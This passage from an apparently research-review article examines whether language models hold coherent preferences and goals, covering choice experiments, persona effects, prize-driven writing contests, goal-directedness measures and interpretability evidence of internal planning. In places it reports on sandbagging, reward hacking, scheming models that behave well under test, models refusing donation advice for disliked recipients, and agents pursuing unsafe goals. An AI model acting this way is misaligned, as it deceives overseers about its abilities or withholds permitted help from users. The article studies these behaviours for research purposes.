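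Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* quotes Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong and weak preferences. Strong preferences persist across reasonable changes of context, wording and framing. Weak preferences are statistical tendencies that appear in the average of many trials but flip under different conditions. A model's preference for saving a life over a small gain in money looks strong, whereas its preferences about how many lives in one country to trade for a life in another look weak.

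Nottingham concludes that utility functions are not a helpful model of language models and suggests describing a language model by the probability of each next step from each state. Random output is a weak reason to reject utility functions, since the standard fitting methods allow for random choice. Dependence on context is a better reason, but a list of probabilities for every possible prompt would be too long to use, and a shorter list would give no prediction for the prompts it left out. Even a utility function that gets only the large differences right compresses thousands of choices into a few hundred numbers.

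### The model or the persona

All these tests assume that the answers come from one agent. If a language model can enact many personas, contradictions between its answers may be no more surprising than disagreement between two people. Andrews therefore recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and testing for coherence only within that role.

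Some evidence suggests that personas have their own preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, report that personas of one model can prefer radically different tasks, although the network seems to represent their preferences in a shared way. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits a separate utility function for each actor and type of outcome. All 28 functions predicted more than 85% of the choices held back for testing, though this does not establish whether such preferences motivate any work. Tak and colleagues found that prompting a model to feel mild fear made it refuse every gamble, while its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A frightened persona can thus be quite consistent while having a different utility function from the calm one.

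Assigning a model a role can make its choices less consistent. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that giving a model a specialist persona, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, substantially reduced its compliance with the axiom of revealed preference. Trhlik and colleagues assigned no personas and changed only the type of document. They can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted.

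Testing each persona separately also has a drawback. If researchers may attribute every contradiction to a change of persona, no set of answers can count against the theory, as with Shah's construction. They can avoid this by specifying the persona before the test, through a prompt or training, and counting any contradictions within it as failures. They also need to check that the same persona appears when people use the model for ordinary work.

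Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about its own modification show why this matters to a developer. When the model was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts, which included the plain question that most researchers use. An evaluator who asked only the plain question would have concluded that the model always puts the human life first.

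## Task experiments: do preferences and goals drive what models do?

In decision theory, a utility function explains what an agent does as well as what it says it prefers. If a model prefers saving pandas to saving cockroaches, we would expect it to work harder when good work helps save pandas than when it helps save cockroaches. Most choice experiments can't test this because they end once the model has named the outcome it prefers.

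### Prizes for good work

Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran such a test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. Some outcomes were political policies. The rest were rescues of a given number of people of one religion or nationality, or of animals of one species. Within any one religion, nationality or species, the models almost always assigned higher utility to saving more lives.

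The models then entered writing contests. In one, a model had to write an essay arguing that cities should replace street parking with bike lanes. It was told that if judges chose its essay as the best, a sponsor would pay for a project to save 60 giant pandas. A second prompt differed only in the prize. One prize came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. The other tasks were abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared each pair of texts without seeing the prizes.

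Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

| Versions compared | Comparisons won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize or dispreferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred prize or help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort, or no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
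| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These figures leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred prizes. The preferred prize did not reliably lead to better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

A maximiser could do equal work for both prizes. Utilities have no natural zero, so even a prize near the bottom of a model's ranking may be better than nothing, and a maximiser with no reason to save effort would then do its best for either prize. But these models weren't doing their best, since asking for more effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations. A maximiser of the fitted utilities would have used that spare ability for the prizes it preferred.

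The preferred side didn't win steadily more often as the gap in utility grew, which suggests that weak preferences don't explain the result. It did win 57% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a companion post on the study, attributes that figure entirely to the political policies, where models seem to have done worse work for policies they ranked low. Models did no better work for preferred policies than for no prize. Letting them reason before writing their essays also made no difference.

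Readers of the post suggested that the models could tell the contest was fake. One reply in the post is that harmful prizes, such as research on bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, appeared in the same kind of prompt and changed the writing. This reply is weaker than it looks, because training against harmful requests could make a model write badly after any mention of bioweapons, whether or not it believed the sponsor was real. The post also gives more direct evidence. When the models reasoned in text, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often treated the contest as real.

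The choice of tasks also limits the result. Strong encouragement did not raise the models' scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, apparently because they were already performing as well as they could. A preferred prize could hardly have improved those scores either, so Zhou and Ackerman picked writing tasks on which effort makes a visible difference.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences models show when choosing between pairs of outcomes are not desires that motivate behaviour, and that misaligned preferences of this kind are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Another explanation is that developers train assistants to do equally good work for every user, including someone raising money for an unpopular animal. A model trained this way might still act on its preferences when a request leaves it more freedom.

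### Advice, refusals and accuracy

For the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether five unnamed frontier models gave donation advice that matched their preferences. They first asked each model about its preferences among 72 possible recipients. In separate conversations, they asked which of two recipients a user should give money to. The two rankings were almost identical, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the researchers asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the models again favoured the ones they preferred, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.91.

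Asking for this kind of advice comes close to measuring the same preference twice, since both questions ask the model to pick a recipient. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own tastes. The refusals are more informative, because all five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they liked less, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences. A user who is refused advice about one charity can't see that the model would have answered about another.

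Slama and colleagues then gave the models a reading test with yes-or-no questions. They told the models in the prompt that the user was in a competition and that correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and the other two showed no clear relationship. The effects were tiny. For example, one model's accuracy was 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred.

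The same model also refused more often to answer for recipients it disliked, and was then more likely to object that answering would be cheating. The competition was the same whoever received the money, so cheating can't have been the whole reason it refused. Another model refused more often for recipients it liked.

On longer tasks with tools, including 16 hacking challenges, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference. They used only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients, and they warn that the test could have missed a small effect.

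Slama and colleagues connect these results to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. A model is unlikely to sandbag for its own ends unless its preferences affect its work. They suggest that the effects may be weak because training for helpfulness suppresses the preferences, which could then reappear in ambiguous situations, or because the preferences are associations learned from text that never had much influence on behaviour. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so they didn't test whether a model would plan to underperform.

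The preferences models express in questionnaires also carry over poorly to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' moves in strategic games with their answers to questionnaires that economists and psychologists developed for people. The models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in their answers than in their moves.

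Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Models gave high ratings to explaining code and low ones to counting to a billion. When the researchers later made a model choose one of two tasks and carry it out, it tended to choose the one it had rated higher. Ratings also correlated with the judged quality of the work, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41.

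*Do LLMs Have Desires?* responds that a model's rating of a task may partly be a forecast of how well it will do. Some of Nahum and colleagues' data support this, because models reported more motivation for tasks they said they could master. Zhou and Ackerman avoid the problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the prize. Nahum and colleagues similarly kept the task the same and added a sentence to it. Calling the task pointless reliably made the work worse. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the reported motivation, but sentences meant to motivate didn't consistently improve the work.

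### Unused ability

A goal stated in the prompt might drive a model's behaviour even if its fitted preferences don't. The difficulty in testing this is that a model may fail because it lacks the skill, as Arghal and colleagues point out about their mazes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

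GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

where R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_able is the average result it would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error of about 10%. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. A model that measures well enough to average 17 cm but only averages 16.5 cm scores 0.75, because it gains 1.5 cm over a random pair when it could have gained 2 cm. A less skilled model that could average only 16.5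 cm, and does, scores 1 for equally tall towers.

To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues gave each model the parts of the task separately. For the tower, they asked it to measure and report the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. A program then simulated the tower task thousands of times, each time adding one of the recorded errors to each block's true height and stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

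Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when measuring was the whole task. In a harder version, which required two towers of roughly equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of its readings, all above 10 cm, were greater than the height of any block in the experiment. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built poor towers.

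Other tasks tested whether models would think hard about how to divide the blocks, and whether they would carry out a plan despite accidents and distracting passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best overall. Both used nearly all of their ability when carrying out plans, although neither did that task perfectly. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost without error when that was all it had to do, but it was no better than the others on the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what it could have built.

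The test doesn't fully separate skill from effort, because a model's result on the measuring task also depends on how many readings it takes. A model that is equally careless in both settings would score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short task needs less goal-directedness than a long one, so the score measures how much a model's effort drops as the task grows. They checked that the drop doesn't come simply from more text in the prompt. They also note that developers may have trained models to finish quickly or write short outputs, in which case a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal.

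Everitt and colleagues ran the experiments in March and April 2025 on models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. The scores therefore can't be applied to the agents of late 2026.

Newer models still sometimes fail to use an ability in a larger task. In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave agents a fixed budget for building tools, which is best spent on a few tools that they can reuse often. Claude Haiku, Claude Opus, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose almost optimally when the problem was an abstract text puzzle, but none chose nearly as well when the tools were scripts they had to write. A Qwen model trained on the abstract puzzle learned to solve reworded puzzles but got no better at choosing scripts. This suggests that the models may be failing to recognise the second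 problem as a version of the first, rather than failing to try.

Agents can also follow a goal too readily. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks that gave them a reason to stop or reconsider, such as an unsafe or impossible goal. On average, the agents showed an intention to continue in 80.8% of cases. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, showed this intention even more often than average but completed only about a fifth of the tasks, so their low completion rates reflect a lack of skill more than caution. An agent can thus neglect useful steps towards its goal and also fail to notice when it should give up the goal.

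### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

A model that misses its goal may be aiming at something else, or it may be unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to distinguish these cases by running a model many times on the same task. If it is pursuing the wrong goal, its results should be wrong in the same way each time. If it is unreliable, they should vary. For numerical answers with a known target, the average squared error divides exactly into two parts:

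error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the average answer to the target, and variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. The variance share is variance divided by error. Suppose the target is 10:

| Answers over many runs | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 10 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
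| 10 or 14, equally often | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the measure for probabilities, and for coding they recorded which tests each program passed. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, and each usually attempted every question at least 30 times.

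The variance share was higher for questions that a model reasoned about for longer. This held for science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than usual also had a higher variance share, although they were about as accurate as the others.

On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer mistakes at every difficulty, but on the hardest questions their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

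Another experiment trained small networks to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others, which makes the lowest point harder to reach. Each network learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, both written as digits. The researchers then ran each network from new starting points, feeding each predicted step back in as the next position.

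Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. For all sizes, variance's share of the error rose as the run went on. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But these networks learned by imitation, and nothing in their training penalised them for ending up in the wrong place. A small error takes such a network to a position it may not have seen in training, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. RL on whole sequences of actions would penalise that drift, so the result may not apply to agents trained that way.

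Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance share. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this method, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also lowered the share slightly, except for Sonnet 4.

The idea behind the paper dates from 2023, when Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, proposed that more intelligent things tend to be more of a "hot mess", meaning that their behaviour fits no single goal. Sohl-Dickstein had asked a small group of fellow researchers to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models. Some ranked them by intelligence, and others by how well a single fixed utility function or a consistent set of goals would explain each one's behaviour. Within each category, the entities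 that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for consistency.

The raters agreed well about intelligence but often disagreed about consistency, so they may have understood the consistency question in different ways. The goals of clever animals and large companies are also harder for an observer to work out, which could make their behaviour look less consistent than it is. The survey recorded opinions about whole patterns of behaviour, while the later experiments measured how errors vary on particular tasks, so neither is strong evidence for the other's results.

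### Disputes over the variance share

Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Critics replied that the variance share doesn't measure the kind of consistency that matters for this prediction.

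Part of their objection is that the variance share does not depend on the size of the error. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has a share of 0, while an extremely capable one whose few errors vary can have a share near 1. The share can also be high when every error is the same. Suppose the target is again 10, and a model answers 10 in 99 runs out of 100 and 14 in the other. Its share is 0.99, although 14 is its only wrong answer. An agent that sabotaged one run in a hundred, always for the same purpose, could have a similar share.

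A system can have a high variance share and still have a goal. If a system either succeeds or fails at a task, and the error is squared as above, the variance share equals the success rate. MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, which goes to the cheese 80% of the time, therefore has a share of 0.8. It still counts as goal-directed under MEG, because it behaves as one would expect an imperfect cheese-seeker to. Inconsistent errors are evidence against a stable wrong goal on the tasks tested, but they don't show that the model has no goal.

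Hägele and colleagues answer that companies already work hard to reduce the total error, and that the open question is what the remaining errors will look like. It is reasonable to measure the share, because if a powerful model departs from its task in different ways from run to run, its copies are less likely to pursue the same harmful plan. After the criticism, they revised their summary to clarify that the measure describes only the make-up of errors, not how consistent a model is when it succeeds.

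The paper's abstract stresses that larger models are more inconsistent in several settings, but critics also pointed out that the variance share fell or stayed about the same in most comparisons by size. The revised summary describes the relationship with size as inconsistent, which fits the data better.

The finding about reasoning length has a different problem, because models reason longer about harder questions. People and machines make more slips on hard questions, and there is no obvious reason for a wrong goal to influence those answers more. The variance share could therefore rise with difficulty whatever effect reasoning has. Comparing attempts at the same question was meant to rule this out. One critic replied that a short argument may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long argument can be found for almost any answer. Longer attempts would then vary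 more because of the question, and the result would be weak evidence about the model.

Only the experiment with reasoning budgets changed the amount of reasoning directly, and its results support the critics. If long reasoning made models inconsistent, a larger budget should have raised the variance share, but larger budgets mostly lowered it slightly. A model may reason for unusually long on one attempt because it has got into difficulty. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

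One theoretical argument for expecting inconsistency is that a language model moves from state to state as it writes, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that do this act as optimisers of a fixed objective. Critics answered that only a vanishingly small fraction write grammatical English, yet developers train models to do so. The fraction would matter only if training picked systems at random.

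Calculating bias requires knowing the right answer, so the main tests used questions with set answers and programs with set tests. Hägele and colleagues accept that this limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals. They divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tests. If the reward is badly chosen, they expect this gap to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will earn that reward more reliably. They therefore think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. The measure also can't detect a scheming model that behaves well in tests, because its hidden goal causes no errors there.

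## Inside the network: evidence of search, planning and represented goals

Two systems can behave alike in every test even though one compares the consequences of its actions and the other follows fixed habits. For example, a maze program that searches for a route and one that looks up its moves in a table may behave differently only after someone moves a wall. Researchers have to look inside such systems to tell them apart before then.

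Researchers mainly use probes, which read information out of a network's activations, and interventions, which change the activations. A large probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes given only the raw input. Even a good probe can pick up information that the network never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, even though the model isn't planning.

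To test whether a network uses what a probe finds, researchers can set some activations to zero, add a fixed pattern to them (steering), or copy them from a run on a different input (patching). If they replace the activations for "goal on the left" with those for "goal on the right" and the agent turns right, the network was using that information. The change in behaviour has to match the change in information, because damaging a network also changes its behaviour.

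### Planning in networks trained on reward

The most detailed evidence of internal planning comes from a network trained by RL to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the network, which was trained on 8 by 8 levels, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, although it runs through its layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

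The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Its only input was the 32 activations that one layer keeps for the square, but it did far better than a probe given the board itself. When drawn as arrows, its predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and a longer route sometimes replaced one that ran into an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded routes came to match its later moves more closely.

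They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random patterns |
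|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore acts on these plans. The evidence that it evaluates them was weaker, because it consisted of examples in which the agent seemed to drop a bad route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the missing mechanism by studying the weights of a similar network. It has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square, and 59 of them hold the plan. In a typical plan channel, a high activation on a square means a box there will go right. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network's weights extend each route a little at a time in the direction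 a push would move the box. Obstacles produce negative activations, and the same weights pass these back along the route until the last part of it disappears. When two routes compete for one box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

This understanding also let Taufeeque and colleagues control the network better than probes had. Changing the channels for the agent's own movements made it take a different action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% when using the probes' patterns. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

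They conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach an objective. Its learned values differ slightly from its reward. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should be worth less, but the strength of a route's activations doesn't depend on its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route joins up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

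The internal-computation claim holds for this network's search, but the network's goal is harder to locate. The backward routes start at the target squares, and the channels that contain the plan also contain any values the network has. Nobody has found a separate utility function in the network that a researcher could read or replace.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Earlier evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained in the same way as AlphaZero, which combines a tree search with a network that proposes moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Changing the activations on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large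 effect on the network's choice of move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, but that this varies greatly with the position.

The network learns partly by imitation, since it is trained to predict how often the tree search visited each move. So a network can learn to look ahead by imitating a system that searches.

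But looking ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would have played after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved. Look-ahead worked normally in the puzzles it failed, but the last layers replaced the winning move, usually a sacrifice, with a safer one. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

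The network also estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of the failures, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. A network can therefore look ahead and evaluate the results correctly without choosing the option it rates highest, so evidence of search inside a system doesn't show that it maximises expected utility.

### Planning a rhyme

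Language models write one token at a time, but they may select a later word before they reach it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" were present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model tended to end on "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers found such activations in only about half of the poems they examined.

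Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write a context that leads up to the word, which they call backward planning. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Their simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to represent the upcoming word "accountant" to choose "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest usually chose "an" correctly. Switching off the largest model's features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and boosting such features in models that had failed made "an" more likely.

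Rhyming couplets need a longer plan, and the results were mostly negative. Steering the larger models at the end of the first line towards a new rhyme often changed the rhyme they wrote. But the words leading up to it made the new rhyme no more likely than the words written without steering did. The models seemed to represent the sound they needed without choosing earlier words to lead up to it, except sometimes in a short phrase such as "in the night".

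*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probing and intervention can give very different results. Models completed couplets such as one that began "She felt a sudden sense of fright". In the largest models from three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the line break produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, but patching at the word "fright" worked well. These two models apparently retrieve the rhyme from the first line's last word when they generate the rhyming word, and make little use of the information at the line break.

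Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more positive. They studied 23 open models, some with only 1 billion parameters, and call implicit planning universal. In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the last word of each couplet and had the model finish the second line again. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line did lead towards it.

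Part of the disagreement comes from where the steering was applied. The steering experiments used whichever position worked best for each model, the last word or the line break, and according to Ma and Rui most of the models were sensitive to steering at the last word. Steering there can change the rhyme even if a model only looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme. The regeneration result is better evidence of planning, but planning one short phrase at a time might produce it. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and, to a lesser extent, Gemma-3-27B show good evidence of holding a choice of rhyme at the line break and using it later.

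All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size. They also suggest that training on text does little to encourage planning, because the training document supplies the correct next word even after the model has predicted a bad one. In RL on a model's own output, the model has to continue from what it has already written, which may encourage planning. Comparing one model before and after such training would test this.

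### A language-model agent in a maze

A rhyme is a very small goal, and a model can reach it without acting in an environment. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B attempt 300 mazes, ten times each, and measured both its moves and its activations. The model saw each maze as text, reasoned briefly and gave one move at a time.

On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. All its moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6% were in grids with the most walls. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against a habit such as the CoinRun agents' tendency to run right.

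Some mazes also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two paths to the goal were equally short and a key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained keys and doors at length and stressed that the model had to pick up the key before it could open the door. Either way, "reach the goal in the fewest steps" predicts most of what the model does, but not its consistent tendency to move towards a useless key.

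The researchers next tried to decode the model's representation of the maze from its activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network used as a probe identified about 75% of cells correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39% in a comparable test. The decoded map placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but it showed the walls poorly. After the model had reasoned, accuracy fell to 60%.

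The result was the opposite for the model's next move, which the probe predicted correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. For longer sequences, the activations from before reasoning were more informative. From them, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the general layout towards representing the next action.

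A decoded map lets researchers test whether a bad move was a sensible response to a mistaken belief. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one. But some of these matches would happen by chance, and the real maze explained the model's behaviour better overall, since 87% of its moves were optimal in the real maze and 82.5% in the decoded one. If the model acted on the decoded map, the second figure should be higher. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improves the match, but it also makes more moves count as correct.

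Intervention experiments gave only weak evidence that the model uses the map the probe found. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, so that a different move was best. Patching any one of the three layers they tested changed none of 456 actions. Patching all layers at once changed the action only when done at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the maze's tokens is close to showing the model a different maze, and replacing every layer just before the answer is close to replacing the answer. They suggest that the relevant information is spread across layers, and they leave the causal question open.

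Even a well-supported map would show only that the model represents where the goal is. The prompt states that position, and a model could represent it without aiming to reach it. Evidence of a represented goal would require an intervention that changes which outcome the agent pursues across many mazes without changing its map.

### A world model without a final goal

The experiments described so far tested particular networks for models of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must have one, whatever their design or training. The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, which the agent sees in full and in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions to achieve it.

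Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then an observer who can give it goals and watch its choices can estimate P, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. If δ is 0.9, the error is also at most 0.07 when the agent succeeds at least a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of 1,001 steps.

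The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a lever opens a door. The agent must pull the lever ten times and commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most four times or that it opens more than four times. A competent agent chooses the likelier result. By changing the number four and noting where the agent switches, the observer can estimate the probability that a pull opens the door.

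Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. In a simulated environment with 20 states, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less restrictive conditions.

The theorem concerns information in the agent's policy. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish that the agent uses a world model to plan. It also doesn't identify the agent's final goals, because the goal is an input. An agent can satisfy the theorem by pursuing whatever goal it receives, without wanting anything of its own. Inferring a goal from behaviour is a separate problem, and the usual methods need a world model as a starting point.

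Language-model agents resemble these agents in taking their goals from a prompt, but they don't clearly meet the competence condition. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the maze, both GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. The more reliably newer agents complete long and varied tasks, the stronger the case that their policies encode an accurate model of their environments.

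### Separating decisions from beliefs

Decision theory treats probabilities and utilities as separate and combines them with a rule. Before language models, much theoretical work on AI safety assumed that advanced AI would have the same structure. If so, a researcher could take out a system's decision process, connect it to a different world model and describe it briefly. Critics reply that a language model mixes probabilities and utilities in a single network, and that its decision-making becomes more complicated with scale instead of approaching a simple ideal.

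AlphaZero comes closest to the assumption, because its engineers wrote the tree search as ordinary code and used it for several games. The trained networks fit the assumption less well. In the Sokoban network, the weights that extend a route also encode how boxes move, so nobody could transfer the planner to a game with different rules. The planner can work on larger Sokoban boards, though. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied those weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 board. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for rhyming, and describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal.

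The critics go too far if they mean that the two can never be separated. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and narrow tasks. Richens and colleagues' method also allows a weaker kind of separation, in which an observer recovers a world model from an agent's behaviour and gives it to another planner. And a user can describe an unfamiliar maze to a language-model agent, or assign it a new goal, without retraining it. The agent's beliefs and task are then partly separate in the prompt, even if the network mixes them. This separation can fail, as in the useless key example, where the instructions named one goal but the model was also drawn to something else.

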